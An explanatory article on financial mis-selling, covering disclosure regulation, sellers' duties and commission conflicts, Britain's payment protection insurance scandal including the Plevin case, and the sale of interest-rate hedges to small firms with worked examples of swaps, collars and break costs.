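# Financial mis-selling: how sales incentives overrode risk disclosure, and what that implies for AI agents that sell

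## What is mis-selling, and what were sellers supposed to tell customers?

Mis-selling is selling a financial product by misdescribing it, leaving out its material risks, or recommending it to someone it does not suit. It has happened with bank accounts, consumer loans, insurance and investments. Customers can lose savings or spend years paying for something they cannot use. A firm that mis-sold a product usually owes its customers compensation, called redress, and the sums can affect the whole banking system. The Bank of England counts the consequences of misconduct by banks, including mis-selling, as a risk to financial stability, according to the National Audit Office's *Financial services mis-selling* (2016).

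Investigators have examined four cases in unusual depth. In each, sellers had a duty to disclose risks, which means telling a customer, before the purchase, what could go wrong and what it would cost.

- Payment protection insurance, Britain. Lenders sold this cover alongside credit cards, mortgages and other loans, to meet the repayments if the borrower lost a job, fell ill or died. Sales began in the 1970s and were heaviest between 1990 and 2010, according to the Financial Conduct Authority's *PPI complaints* (2023).
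- Interest-rate hedges, Britain. During the 2000s banks sold small firms contracts that were supposed to protect them against a rise in the interest on their loans.
- Minibonds, Hong Kong. In the years before the American investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, retail banks sold the public these notes, whose returns depended on the solvency of several well-known borrowers and on Lehman itself.
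- Banking, financial advice, pensions and insurance, Australia. A public inquiry under the former judge Kenneth Hayne began work in December 2017 and delivered the Royal Commission into Misconduct in the Banking, Superannuation and Financial Services Industry's *Final Report* (2019) in February 2019.

### Three forms of mis-selling

The simplest form of mis-selling is a false statement, such as telling a saver that a bond guarantees her capital when it does not. Exaggeration also counts. The Financial Services Authority, which regulated British finance until 2013, worried about staff who overstated a product's benefits and played down its limits.

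Leaving out a risk is harder to catch. A salesman may tell a saver only true things but never mention that she cannot withdraw her money for six years. If they talk in person, the paperwork won't show the omission. The Financial Services Authority's *Risks to customers from financial incentives* (2013), a review of 22 firms, found that few of those selling face to face had fully thought through how to monitor what their staff said.

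The third form is an unsuitable recommendation, which is mis-selling even if the seller describes the product accurately and completely. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between British customers and financial firms, gives the example of a man it calls Alan. He had just retired and wanted an income to supplement his pension. An investment firm graded his attitude to risk as "adventurous" and advised him to put £80,000 into a bond that invested in overseas property funds. Within months he had lost a significant part of it. The Ombudsman Service concluded that the bond did not suit him and that the grade did not reflect his circumstances, since he could not replace any capital he lost.

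The three forms often occur together, but they need different remedies. Better information addresses the first two but does little, on its own, for the third. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Suitability of investments* states that "transparency isn't the same as suitability," so a firm that gave a customer literature explaining every risk is still responsible for advice that was wrong for that customer.

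The Financial Services Authority defined mis-selling more widely, as any failure to deliver fair outcomes to consumers. It listed four such outcomes: customers are treated fairly, receive clear and accurate information before they buy, are sold suitable products if the firm gives advice, and understand the product's key features and whether they are getting advice. Under this definition, a salesman can mis-sell by wearing a customer down, even if he says nothing false and recommends nothing. It is also harder for a firm to know what to avoid than under a ban on false statements. One firm told the National Audit Office that companies had become reluctant to launch new products, because a product that proved unsuitable for some buyers might later count as mis-sold.

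A loss alone does not prove mis-selling on any of these definitions. Investments can fall in value, and a borrower who stops paying the mortgage may lose the house. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Principles for Businesses* (2025) treats both as risks inherent in the product. A firm must avoid causing foreseeable harm, but it need not prevent an inherent risk if it reasonably believes the customer understood and accepted that risk. Most disputes are about whether this condition was met. Whether the belief is reasonable depends on the nature of the product and the quality of the firm's explanations, among other things, so a seller who concealed a risk cannot claim that the customer accepted it.

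The Financial Ombudsman Service therefore assesses advice against the customer's circumstances when the firm gave it, and counts a later change only if the firm could have foreseen it. In one decision, a couple, Mr and Mrs L, had lost money on an investment over a fairly short stretch of turbulent markets. The plan was to hold it for at least five years, and nobody had guaranteed what they would get back. In their case, poor performance did not make the advice unsuitable.

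By the same test, a pensioner advised to put money he cannot spare into a risky fund has had bad advice even if the fund doubles. He is unlikely to complain, though, so much mis-selling probably goes unnoticed until markets fall. Complaints are also a poor measure of current mis-selling because, as the National Audit Office pointed out, they may concern sales made years earlier.

### Regulation by disclosure

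Regulators mostly relied on disclosure rather than judging each product on its merits and keeping the bad ones off the market. Hong Kong before 2011 was a clear example. Its approach rested on two pillars, according to the Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Regulation of the distribution of Lehman Brothers-related Minibonds and structured financial products*.

Under the first pillar, a company that wanted to offer an investment such as the minibonds to the public had to write a prospectus setting out its terms and risks, and the Securities and Futures Commission, the city's markets regulator, had to authorise the text. Commission staff checked each draft against a list of contents set by statute, and the issuer's directors took responsibility for the accuracy of the prospectus. The Commission did not rule on whether the investment was a good one, and authorisation did not imply that it suited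 any particular investor. Martin Wheatley, the Commission's chief executive at the time, told legislators that refusing a prospectus that met the legal requirements would have been an abuse of power.

The second pillar, the bank or broker at the point of sale, was responsible for that judgement. If it recommended a product, it had to assess whether the product suited the individual customer. In outline, the provider publishes the facts, the seller explains them and the customer decides.

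There is a reasonable case for this approach. People differ in what they can afford to lose, and a regulator cannot know what each saver needs. The Financial Conduct Authority starts from the general principle that consumers should take responsibility for their decisions. Companies can also bring out new products without waiting for official approval.

The weak points are the assumptions about the other two parties. The customer has to read, understand and act on what the provider has published, and researchers have since tested by experiment whether customers do. The explanation comes from someone who may not want the customer to dwell on it. In 2016, some representatives of consumers and firms told the National Audit Office that the Financial Conduct Authority still relied too heavily on detailed disclosure requirements and paid too little attention to whether people understood what they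 were buying.

### Duties, with and without advice

British sellers in the 2000s had to follow a set of general Principles, most of which are still in the rulebook. Four apply directly to selling. A firm must have due regard to its customers' interests and treat them fairly, communicate in a way that is "clear, fair and not misleading", manage conflicts of interest fairly, and take reasonable care that its advice is suitable for any customer entitled to rely on its judgement. In July 2023 a stricter rule, the Consumer Duty, replaced the first two in most retail business. It requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for customers.

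A recommended product is suitable if it fits the customer's needs, means and willingness to bear loss. Advisers can't judge this without asking questions, so they also have a duty to know the customer. Since 2001, British firms that recommend investments have had to find out about the client's knowledge and experience, financial situation and objectives. When the Ombudsman Service reviews a complaint, it also considers factors such as the client's age, debts and capacity to bear loss. Capacity to bear loss is separate from attitude to risk, so a questionnaire that asks only about willingness will miss people who are willing to gamble but can't afford to.

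Hong Kong's Commission set out much the same duties for sellers in May 2007. They had to know their clients, understand the products they recommended, match products to clients, pass on all material information, employ competent staff and keep a written record of the reasons for each recommendation. For derivatives, contracts whose value depends on some other price or event, sellers also had to make sure the client understood the risks and could afford the losses. This stricter duty formally applied to the minibonds because they contained derivatives.

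Customers could not easily enforce these duties themselves. The Hong Kong code lacked the force of law, although breaking it might put a firm's licence in doubt. In Britain a private customer cannot sue for damages over a breach of the Principles. Enforcement depended largely on a regulator noticing a breach or on customers complaining.

A seller's duties to the customer also depend on the kind of sale. In an advised sale, the seller recommends a product. In an information-only sale, which British regulators usually call "non-advised", the seller supplies facts and leaves the choice to the customer. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Advice or information* distinguishes the two by whether the seller gives an opinion. Advice amounts to recommending a course of action, while information consists of facts or figures. A website that lists investments without comment and links to their documents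 is, in the regulator's view, giving information. A bank employee who looks over a customer's savings and tells her which fund to choose is giving advice.

When a seller provides only information, the customer generally loses the most demanding protection, the seller's duty to judge whether the product is right for her. The seller must still give her clear information and treat her fairly. Under the Consumer Duty, a firm that sells without advice may assume that the customer wants to buy the product and enjoy its full benefits, unless it knows or ought to know otherwise.

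This gives a firm a reason to sell by providing information without advice, and the line between the two is easy to blur on the telephone or across a counter. A clerk can praise a product warmly, hand over a leaflet and record that he gave no advice, while the customer may well go home thinking that the bank recommended it. The UK government has reported that some firms have the opposite problem and hold back useful guidance for fear that it will turn out to be regulated advice. The Financial Services Authority had good reason to count it as an unfair outcome when customers do not know whether they are getting information or advice.

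### Who gains from a sale

The seller who owes all these duties also earns money when the customer buys. This is a conflict of interest, because a person who ought to serve a customer's interests stands to gain by neglecting them. The customer relies on the seller, who knows more than she does. The Financial Conduct Authority gives four reasons why retail customers need a high level of protection: they have little bargaining power, they are prone to biases, they may lack experience of the products, and the firm often knows things that they do not.

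The gain is often commission, a payment to the seller for each sale, usually from the product's provider. If two funds would serve a saver about equally well, but one pays her adviser £50 and the other £400, he has a reason to prefer the second that has nothing to do with her. The conflict is sharper when she would do best to buy nothing, because honest advice then earns him nothing. Commission also discourages risk disclosure, because every risk he explains properly makes her a little more likely to refuse. The disclosure rules therefore rely on people who stand to lose money by following them.

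None of this is misconduct in itself. The Financial Services Authority did not object to incentive schemes unless they worked at the customer's expense, and British firms must manage conflicts of interest but need not remove them. Australian law goes further with some payments to financial advisers, which it calls conflicted remuneration.

A sales incentive is pay, promotion or status that depends on how much a person or firm sells. For the firm, it is the profit on the product or the provider's commission, and for an employee it may be this month's bonus or keeping the job. A rule that deals with one of these incentives may not affect the other. Many British firms did not hold their staff back, even though the firm would probably still exist when the complaints came in and the employee might have moved on. The National Audit Office concluded that many firms appeared to have judged the immediate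 benefits of mis-selling to be greater than the later cost of compensation and fines. A firm that makes that calculation has little reason to look closely at what its sales staff tell customers.

The Financial Services Authority found that some sales managers played a large part in checking their teams' sales even though their own bonuses rose with the volume sold. Abolishing bonuses does not necessarily relieve the pressure to sell, since employers can also apply it through sales targets and performance reviews, and the Authority warned firms against moving the risk there. Three years later, its successor had done what the National Audit Office considered useful work on bonus schemes for retail sales staff, but still had no integrated picture of whether firms and their staff could profit from mis-selling.

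## How was payment protection insurance sold in Britain to people it would not cover?

Payment protection insurance, or PPI, covered borrowers' loan repayments for a time if illness, redundancy or another misfortune stopped them from earning. Firms sold it with credit cards, mortgages, store cards, student loans and business loans.

Some people had good reason to buy payment protection insurance. A couple with one income, a mortgage and no savings could lose their home after a few months of illness. The Financial Conduct Authority accepts that the insurance helped some customers, but criticises firms for selling it too widely, often at poor value, to many people who had little need of it.

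### What the policies left out

PPI policies had exclusions, as most insurance does. They commonly excluded illnesses the customer already had when she took out the policy, and many gave self-employed people little or no cover for loss of work. A self-employed builder with a history of back trouble could pay the full premium with almost no chance of a successful claim.

Customers had little chance of noticing that a policy did not cover them until they fell ill and needed the money. The BBC's *PPI deadline prompted millions of new cases, says regulator* (2020) describes Michele Barker, from Gravesend, who had PPI on a credit card for 20 years although it would never have paid out. She eventually received £22,500 in compensation, including interest.

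Other customers could have claimed but had little need for the insurance. For example, an employee whose contract gives her six months on full pay when she is ill already has most of what the policy offers. A seller could learn this only by asking about her job and health, and the answers might end the sale.

### The single premium

Some customers paid for PPI through a regular monthly premium, which they could stop by cancelling. Others paid a single premium for the whole term, which the lender added to the loan at the start, so they also paid interest on the insurance.

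In a hypothetical case, a woman borrows £10,000 over five years at 1 per cent a month, and the lender adds a single premium of £2,000.

| | Loan alone | Loan with the premium added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amount borrowed | £10,000 | £12,000 |
| Monthly repayment | £222 | £267 |
| Total repaid over five years | £13,347 | £16,016 |

The borrower repays £2,669 for a £2,000 policy because the premium is added to her loan and accrues interest. The salesperson would probably tell her only that cover adds £44 a month. If commission is 70 per cent of the premium, which was within the normal range for PPI on personal loans, £1,400 goes to the seller. With interest, she repays about £1,870 for the commission alone.

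If she pays off the loan after two years, she still owes £1,339 on the premium, including three years of cover she no longer needs. A refund in proportion to the unused time would be £1,200 and would nearly clear the debt. Some policies refunded less. With a refund of £500, she would have to pay the remaining £839 herself.

### A sale at the lender's desk

Out-Law News (2009) reported that nearly 95 per cent of the PPI policies issued in 2007 went to people who were taking out a loan, credit card or mortgage at the same time. These customers had come to borrow, and by the time the insurance came up they had described their finances and perhaps heard that the lender would approve them. They were unlikely to break off and compare insurers.

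In 2010 the Financial Services Authority listed the ways such a sale could be "substantially flawed". The High Court's *British Bankers Association v The Financial Services Authority* (2011) sets out the list, which covers nearly every stage of the conversation.

When quoting a price, a clerk might give a single monthly figure that already included the insurance, or let the customer think that the lender favoured insured applicants. Either way, she would not know that the cover was optional. If she hesitated, the clerk might press her. Some people said they had never knowingly bought PPI, according to the New Law Journal's *Customer satisfaction* (2011).

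A clerk who recommended the policy had to take reasonable care that it suited the customer and that the customer could claim on it. Two or three questions would usually have been enough to check, such as whether the customer was self-employed or seeing a doctor about anything, but a clerk whose bonus depended on the sale had a reason not to ask them.

The policy document listed the exclusions, so a firm that handed it over, or posted it a week later, could show that it had supplied the information. But the regulator required firms to disclose significant exclusions clearly and in good time before the customer committed. Customers also needed to know the full cost of the policy, including the interest on a single premium, and whether they would get a fair refund if they repaid the loan early.

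At the end the customer signed an application form recording that she wanted insurance, and years later that form might be the only evidence of what had happened.

### Mrs Plevin's loan

Susan Plevin's 2006 purchase of payment protection insurance is unusually well documented because her case reached the UK Supreme Court. The judgment, *Plevin v Paragon Personal Finance Limited* (2014), describes her as a widowed 59-year-old college lecturer with a mortgage and various other debts. A credit broker, LLP Processing, put an unsolicited leaflet through her door offering to refinance her debts. She telephoned, and during the call the broker filled in a form about her demands and needs.

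The broker proposed a loan of £34,000 over ten years from the lender Paragon, with five years of PPI from the insurer Norwich Union. Paragon would add the £5,780 premium to the loan, bringing her borrowing to £39,780. Because she was to repay the whole sum over ten years, she would have kept paying for the insurance, with interest, for five years after it ran out.

She had little use for it. Her barristers pointed out that she had no dependants, already had life insurance, and had generous sickness and redundancy benefits through her job.

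The broker disclosed the policy to her in a letter that quoted the premium and enclosed a document of key facts about the cover, a borrower's guide and an application form, on which she asked for the insurance. A Paragon employee then telephoned her, but only to check her identity and the details of the loan as a safeguard against money laundering, not to establish whether the deal suited her.

She did not know how the £5,780 premium was divided. The broker took £1,870 and Paragon kept £2,280, so 71.8 per cent of the premium was commission. Norwich Union, which carried the risk, received £1,630. The borrower's guide mentioned that the lending company paid commission, but it gave no amount and did not name the recipients.

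No rule required the broker or the lender to tell her more. The detailed insurance rules required sellers to disclose commission only to commercial customers who asked. The Financial Services Authority chose this approach deliberately in 2002 and 2003. It reasoned that an investor needs to know how much of her money is invested, whereas someone who buys insurance can see both the price and the cover. It regarded commission as a cost of selling, like advertising. The Authority also expected customers to shop around and spot poor value, and it worried that more figures would overload them.

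This argument was reasonable for car insurance, which people compare every year, but it fitted PPI badly. The Authority knew that customers who bought insurance in a package had less scope to shop around, but it thought a separately stated premium would protect such customers well enough. Mrs Plevin's premium was stated separately, and that did not protect her.

### Why competition did not bring the price down

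Sellers kept more than half the price of payment protection insurance, a margin that ought to attract cheaper rivals. In September 2005 the charity Citizens Advice made a super-complaint, a formal complaint about a whole market, to the Office of Fair Trading. The Office referred the market to the Competition Commission in February 2007, and the Commission investigated it for almost two years.

It found that commission on PPI sold with personal loans was typically between 50 and 80 per cent of the premium. Brokers earned much less for introducing the loan, so a large part of their profit came from the insurance. The insurer was left with between 20 and 50 per cent of the premium to cover claims, its own costs and its profit, which put a rough limit on what customers as a group could get back.

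The Commission provisionally estimated that companies were overcharging customers by more than £1.4 billion a year (Alcock, 2008, *Borrowers overcharged £1.4bn a year for loan insurance*). Premiums came to about £3.8 billion in 2007, so the overcharge was probably more than a third of what customers paid.

The Competition Commission's *PPI* (2009) attributes this to what it calls the point-of-sale advantage. Many borrowers did not know they could buy PPI from anyone but their lender. They rarely compared prices or switched. An independent insurer with a better policy could not reach them while they were considering PPI, so the lender faced no competition at the point of sale.

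As its main remedy, the Commission therefore decided to forbid lenders to sell PPI with the credit or for seven days afterwards, although a customer who wanted the cover could ring back after 24 hours. It also banned single premiums, partly because the refund terms discouraged people from switching. Sellers would have to give each customer a personal quotation and an annual statement, advertise the price in a common form (the monthly cost of each £100 of monthly benefit), and reveal on request how much of their premium income they paid out in claims.

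Five banking groups stopped selling single-premium PPI at the end of January 2009, as the Commission was about to publish its report. Barclays challenged the selling ban before the Competition Appeal Tribunal. The Tribunal agreed with the bank on one point, that the Commission had not considered the inconvenience to customers who would rather arrange everything at once, and told the Commission to reconsider.

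The Competition Commission then surveyed borrowers and reported the results in *Payment protection insurance market investigation* (2010). Between 50 and 60 per cent, depending on the product, would find a delay before buying cover inconvenient, while 30 to 36 per cent liked the idea. Those buying cover for a personal loan valued getting it on the spot, rather than ringing back a day later, at £9 a month, which was more than the Commission would have expected. The average premium was £30.50 a month. Using a model, the Commission estimated that a delay would cut sales of personal-loan PPI by about 20 per cent, before any benefit from competition.

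The Commission kept the ban anyway, because it expected customers to gain more from lower prices than they lost in convenience. It admitted that its model left consumers worse off under some combinations of assumptions, but thought those combinations unlikely. A 2011 order put the remedies into force. The Commission's successor, the Competition and Markets Authority, revoked the order on 4 November 2026, according to its *PPI Market Investigation Order 2011 (as varied in 2018)*.

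### Fines, complaints and the banks' day in court

The Competition Commission dealt with prices. The Financial Services Authority, which took over the regulation of insurance selling in 2005, was responsible for how firms treated individual customers. It reviewed PPI sales repeatedly and fined some sellers. According to the trade publication Life Insurance International, two of the more notable fines were £610,000 for GE Capital Bank in 2007 and £1.085 million for HFC Bank, part of HSBC, in early 2008. The HFC fine equals the commission that Paragon kept on about 475 loans like Mrs Plevin's. Fines of that size were unlikely to make a large lender stop selling PPI.

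Customers complained to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which found in their favour in 89 per cent of the PPI cases it decided in the year to March 2009. Its chairman had written to the Authority in July 2008 to say that individual complaints were the wrong way to deal with a failure this widespread. He warned that less confident people would not complain and that many others would complain with little chance of success. He called those who had come forward so far "a tiny fraction of those who would be entitled to redress".

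In August 2010 the Authority published its response, which told firms how to judge complaints about past sales. If a sale had one of the substantial flaws, the firm should assume that the customer would not have bought the policy, unless the evidence pointed the other way. Firms also had to look for the causes of the complaints they received and consider compensating customers in the same position who had not complained.

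The British Bankers' Association, the banks' trade body, asked the High Court to declare all this unlawful. Nemo Personal Finance, a lender that had sold over 15,000 PPI policies between 2005 and 2009, supported the challenge. The banks' case rested on three arguments about the Authority's general Principles.

- Because customers cannot sue a firm for breaking a Principle, the banks said, Parliament must have meant the Principles to govern relations between firms and their regulator. They could not then be a ground for paying customers compensation by another route.
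- The Authority had written detailed rules on selling insurance. A firm that had followed them, the banks said, should not have to pay because its conduct also fell short of a vaguer Principle.
- Parliament had created a special procedure for compensating customers after widespread failures, with safeguards for firms. The banks said that the Authority was getting round it by telling firms to look beyond the people who had complained.

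The second argument had some force. A bank that had checked its sales process against the detailed rules would have wanted to know, at the time of the sale, what else it might have to answer for. But the Principles had applied to PPI sales since 2005, and the Authority's handbook stated explicitly that they went beyond its detailed rules.

Mr Justice Ouseley dismissed the challenge on every ground in April 2011. He accepted the Authority's answer on the right to sue, that a firm still has an obligation even when customers cannot enforce it in court. The Ombudsman Service must by law decide what is "fair and reasonable in all the circumstances", and its rules require it to take the regulator's standards into account. Karen Brown, writing for the motor finance trade press, summarised the outcome on the detailed rules as legitimate gap-filling. The Principles covered matters the rules did not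 address, without contradicting them.

The banks announced in May that they would not appeal. The Financial Services Authority said that customers had made more than 1.5 million complaints by then. Fountain Court's *FSA wins landmark judicial review on PPI mis-selling* (2011), a note by a barristers' chambers, put the cost of the disputed measures at between £1.1 billion and £3.2 billion. The bill for PPI has since passed £38 billion, although that includes payments the 2011 estimate was not meant to cover.

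### Plevin and the hidden commission

Some of those later payments resulted from Mrs Plevin's case. She had sued both the broker and the lender, Paragon, in 2009. The broker had gone into liquidation, and she settled that claim for £3,000, which a statutory compensation scheme paid. Her claim against Paragon relied on the Consumer Credit Act, which lets a court reopen a loan if the relationship between lender and borrower is unfair. Once a borrower alleges unfairness, the lender has to disprove it.

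Lower courts had to follow an earlier Court of Appeal decision, *Harrison v Black Horse*, in which a lender had kept 87 per cent of the premium. The judge in that case called this "quite startling" but held that the relationship was fair because the lender had broken none of the regulator's rules. The judges who applied the ruling to Mrs Plevin's claim did so with dismay.

In November 2014 the Supreme Court held unanimously that *Harrison* was wrong. Lord Sumption reasoned that the rules set minimum standards, which a seller either meets or does not, while fairness under the Act depends on everything about the relationship, including what the borrower could be expected to know and how much choice she had. A lender can therefore obey every rule and still have an unfair relationship with a customer.

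Lord Sumption accepted that Mrs Plevin must have known the broker was earning something, since she was not paying it herself. But he held that at some point commission becomes so large that it is unfair to leave the customer ignorant of it. He did not say where that point lies, only that 71.8 per cent was well past it. He reasoned that anyone sensible who learned that more than two thirds of her premium was going to intermediaries would ask whether the insurance was worth buying. Mrs Plevin might not have found a cheaper policy in the market at the time, but she did not have to buy the insurance at all.

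Her other argument, that nobody had properly assessed whether the insurance suited her, failed against Paragon. The UK Supreme Court held that the rules gave that job to the broker, which was not Paragon's agent. So the lender, which had kept the largest share of the premium, was not responsible for the policy's suitability, and the broker no longer existed.

The judgment gave customers a second way to win compensation. A customer whose clerk had explained the policy properly might still have a claim if the commission was very high and nobody had told her. The Financial Conduct Authority wrote rules for such complaints and made firms write to customers whose mis-selling complaints they had already rejected. Firms sent 1.3 million of these letters, according to the regulator's *Payment protection insurance complaints deadline Progress Report* (2018). Lawyers have since used the same reasoning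 in disputes over car loans.

### The deadline and the totals

The Financial Conduct Authority gave customers until 29 August 2019 to complain because it wanted to bring the matter to an end. The banks had lobbied hard for a cut-off date, but some consumer groups objected that people would lose money they were owed. Eighteen firms paid £42.2 million for a two-year publicity campaign, which featured an animatronic head of Arnold Schwarzenegger. The deadline has exceptions, including one for some customers whose insurer later rejects a claim, and it does not apply to court claims.

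The complaints deadline produced a rush, with firms receiving 1.4 million complaints in August 2019 alone. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Payment protection insurance complaints deadline* (2020) gives a total of over 32.4 million complaints and more than £38 billion in redress since 2011, the largest exercise of its kind in British history. The BBC puts the number of policies sold at up to 64 million. Towards the end of the exercise, the average payment was about £2,000 for a mis-sold policy and £740 for undisclosed commission.

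### What the complaints can and cannot show

The complaints show a good deal about PPI sales, but these numbers cannot be used to calculate what share of sales were improper.

Firms upheld 87 per cent of the PPI complaints they decided between July 2018 and November 2019 where the customer had actually had a policy. Based on this figure, the BBC reported that firms had mis-sold PPI to nine out of ten people who complained in the final months, but the 87 per cent combines two tests. Firms found mis-selling in 71 per cent of the complaints they assessed for it, and unfair commission in 54 per cent of those they assessed for that. If firms applied the commission test only to the 29 per cent where they had not found mis-selling, it would add about 16 points, which brings the total to 87. On that reading, mis-selling accounts for about seven in ten of these complaints.

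The 87 per cent uphold rate leaves out complaints from people who had never had PPI. These accounted for 1.7 million of the 6.7 million decisions firms made in the period. Including them lowers the share of complaints upheld to about 65 per cent, and the share upheld for mis-selling to about 53 per cent.

Claims management companies, which pursue compensation for customers in return for a share of it, account for some of the baseless cases. In the last 14 months before the deadline, firms received 46.7 million enquiries about whether a person had ever had PPI. Claims companies sent 92 per cent of them, mostly as bulk spreadsheets. Firms found a past policy in about 19 per cent of the enquiries that remained after they removed repeats and other invalid requests. A name on such a spreadsheet does not show that the person remembers a bad sale, or any sale. Claims companies say many of their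 clients would never have claimed without them, which may well be true. Customers submitted 55 per cent of the complaints themselves, so claims companies cannot explain the whole volume.

Another reason to treat the Ombudsman Service's figures with care is that the share of complaints it upholds depends mainly on how well firms decide complaints. A case reaches the Service only after the firm has had a chance to settle it. The Service upheld 89 per cent of PPI complaints in 2008–09, but only 21 per cent in 2018–19 and 17 per cent in the first three quarters of the following year. Once firms were paying most of the good complaints, the remainder were weaker, so the fall does not mean that most of the later complainants had been sold their policies properly.

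Complainants also do not represent all buyers. People with a grievance are more likely to complain, so the rate among those who stayed silent may be lower. But the least confident customers were often the least likely to complain, and someone who never tried to claim may not know that her policy was useless. The rules also favoured the customer where a sale was badly flawed, by requiring the firm to assume that she would otherwise have refused the insurance. That is a fair way to settle a dispute about an old conversation, but it means that some of those compensated would have bought the policy anyway.

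If most of the £38 billion went out in payments of around £2,000, firms made roughly 19 million awards, or about three for every ten policies sold. The average payment may have been different in earlier years, one award may cover several policies, and the smaller payments for commission would raise the number of awards. The figure probably underestimates improper sales, because it leaves out mis-sold customers who never complained.

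The banks' own decisions are better evidence that mis-selling was widespread. They had fought the standards in court and had to pay for each complaint they accepted, yet they upheld roughly 70 per cent of the mis-selling complaints they assessed from 2014 onwards. Rogue clerks could not have produced that rate across so many firms over so many years.

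## Why did small firms not know what their interest-rate hedges could cost?

A small firm that bought an interest-rate hedge often paid nothing at the start, and what it eventually paid depended on where interest rates went over the next five or ten years. People who bought payment protection insurance, by contrast, paid a premium they could usually find in their paperwork.

British banks sold about 29,000 interest-rate hedges to smaller customers between 2001 and 2011, about 60 per cent of them from 2005 to 2008, according to *Lessons Learned Review* (Swift, 2021), written for the directors of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). In the busiest years, some banks lowered the minimum loan size for which they would offer a hedge (*Interest Rate Hedging Products*, a June 2012 factsheet from the Financial Services Authority, the FCA's predecessor). Interest rates collapsed in 2008.

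### Four ways to hedge a loan

Suppose a firm borrows £1 million and pays only the interest, at one percentage point above a variable market rate. With the market rate at 5 per cent, the firm pays 6 per cent, or £5,000 a month. If the market rate rises to 7 per cent, the monthly payment rises to £6,667, which the firm may be unable to afford. A hedge is a second contract, usually with the same bank, that has its own payments.

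A swap fixes the firm's interest rate. The firm promises to pay the bank 5 per cent a year on £1 million, the bank promises to pay the firm the market rate, and only the difference changes hands. If the market rate is 7 per cent, the bank pays the firm £1,667 a month, which cancels the rise in the loan interest. If it is 0.5 per cent, the loan interest drops to £1,250 a month, but the firm owes the bank another £3,750 under the swap, so it pays £5,000 in total, the same as when the rate is 7 per cent.

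A cap works more like insurance. The firm pays a premium upfront, and if the market rate rises above an agreed level, say 6 per cent, the bank pays the excess. If rates fall, the firm keeps the benefit. It cannot lose more than the premium on the cap.

A collar has no premium. In return for the cap, the firm agrees to pay the bank the shortfall if the market rate falls below a floor, say 4.5 per cent. A structured collar has a harsher floor. In the version Swift describes, if the market rate is one percentage point below the floor, the firm pays that point plus another.

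The table shows the firm's monthly payments on the £1 million loan, with the hedge included.

| | Market rate 7% | Market rate 5% | Market rate 0.5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No hedge | £6,667 | £5,000 | £1,250 |
| Swap at 5% | £5,000 | £5,000 | £5,000 |
| Cap at 6% (plus premium) | £5,833 | £5,000 | £1,250 |
| Collar, 4.5% to 6% | £5,833 | £5,000 | £4,583 |
| Structured collar, 4.5% to 6% | £5,833 | £5,000 | £7,917 |

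A firm that bought the structured collar because it feared a £6,667 bill would owe £7,917 while its unhedged competitors paid £1,250.

In one such case published by the FCA, a small business applied for a five-year loan. The bank did not insist on a hedge but persuaded the firm to buy a structured collar, and when rates fell sharply the firm's monthly payments went up. Paul Adcock, whose family sold electrical goods in Norfolk, told the Telegraph in 2012 that what seems to have been a similar contract, arranged by Barclays on a £970,000 loan, had cost him "the best part of £180,000" on top of his loan repayments.

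### The charge for leaving

In the FCA's other published case, a bank made a hedge a condition of a loan, and the firm's ordinary ten-year swap held its payments at £5,000 a month. When interest rates fell, the firm asked to leave the swap so it could benefit. The bank told it that leaving would cost £200,000.

This charge, the break cost, is the present value of what the firm still owes under the swap. Suppose the firm with the £1 million loan is two years into a ten-year swap at 5 per cent, and rates have fallen so that a new customer could fix for the remaining eight years at 2.25 per cent. The firm has promised to pay 2.75 points more than that, which is £27,500 a year, or £220,000 over the eight years. Money due later is worth less today, so discounting at 2.25 per cent reduces the total to about £199,000. Bankers call this calculation marking to market. If rates had risen instead, the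 bank would have owed the firm.

The break cost grows with the fall in rates and with the time left on the hedge. Central banks tend to cut rates in a recession, so the break cost is likely to be largest when a struggling firm wants to sell its premises, repay its loan or move to another bank. Some banks also sold hedges that ran for years after the loan ended, which left the customer bound to a contract that no longer protected it against anything. A cap has no break cost, because the customer has already paid for it and owes nothing more.

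### What the banks explained

Banks typically presented hedges as protection against rising rates, according to the FCA (2021). This was accurate, and many of the customers who complained to the FSA had bought hedges for that reason. But they said nobody had properly explained how large the exit charge could be or what would happen if the base rate fell a long way. The FSA spent two months examining sales files, complaints and telephone calls, and spoke to more than 100 customers. It found poor disclosure of exit costs, staff who had not checked whether customers understood the risk, and supposedly non-advised sales that strayed into advice, though practice varied from bank to bank.

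The documents usually mentioned break costs. In *Crestsign v NatWest* (2014), the bank had warned in writing that these could be "substantial" and that it would calculate them by reference to market conditions. A customer who read this could not tell whether to expect a charge of £2,000 or £200,000. The judge thought the wording might well have prompted a customer to ask more, but held that the bank need not volunteer the detail to one who did not ask. In 2012, however, the FSA had decided that calling the costs substantial, with no indication of scale, was not enough. It required banks to give an indicative figure or explain how a customer could work one out, and it kept this standard when pressed to relax it.

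To manage their lending, banks estimated how much each customer might owe on a hedge if rates moved very badly. Customers did not normally see these estimates, and several judges held that they had no right to see them. The Court of Appeal described the estimate made by Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) as an internal, subjective figure that a complex computer program produced from a large number of scenarios.

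A bank can show what a three-point fall in interest rates would cost a customer without predicting one. A short table of break costs for falls of one, two and three points would have given most customers the information they needed. The banks do have some defence, because any worked example depends on an assumption about future rates, and a customer may mistake it for a forecast. In *Thornbridge v Barclays*, none of the bank's illustrations showed a fall as steep as the real one, and the judge held that only hindsight made such low rates look foreseeable.

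Few small firms could have found out elsewhere what their hedges might cost. A former bank trader who later advised customers told Swift that businesses had "pretty much nowhere" to find independent advice.

### Profit on the day of the sale

Firms paid no premium for swaps and collars, so these hedges could look free. A bank can earn its profit on such a contract through the rate it quotes. Suppose it could fix for ten years at 4.8 per cent in the wholesale market and offers the firm 5 per cent. The extra 0.2 points come to £2,000 a year on £1 million, and ten years of those payments are worth about £15,600 today. Banks value these contracts by the present value of the expected payments, so a bank that marks its contracts to market could record that gain as soon as the customer signed. The customer would start with a contract worth about minus £15,600, and no invoice would show the charge.

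The same margin on a five-year swap is worth about £8,700, so a seller who earns money on each contract has a reason to prefer longer ones. The FSA found "over-hedging", where the hedge was larger than the loan or lasted longer. In the FCA's ten-year case, the bank and the independent reviewer later agreed that a properly informed customer would have chosen five years.

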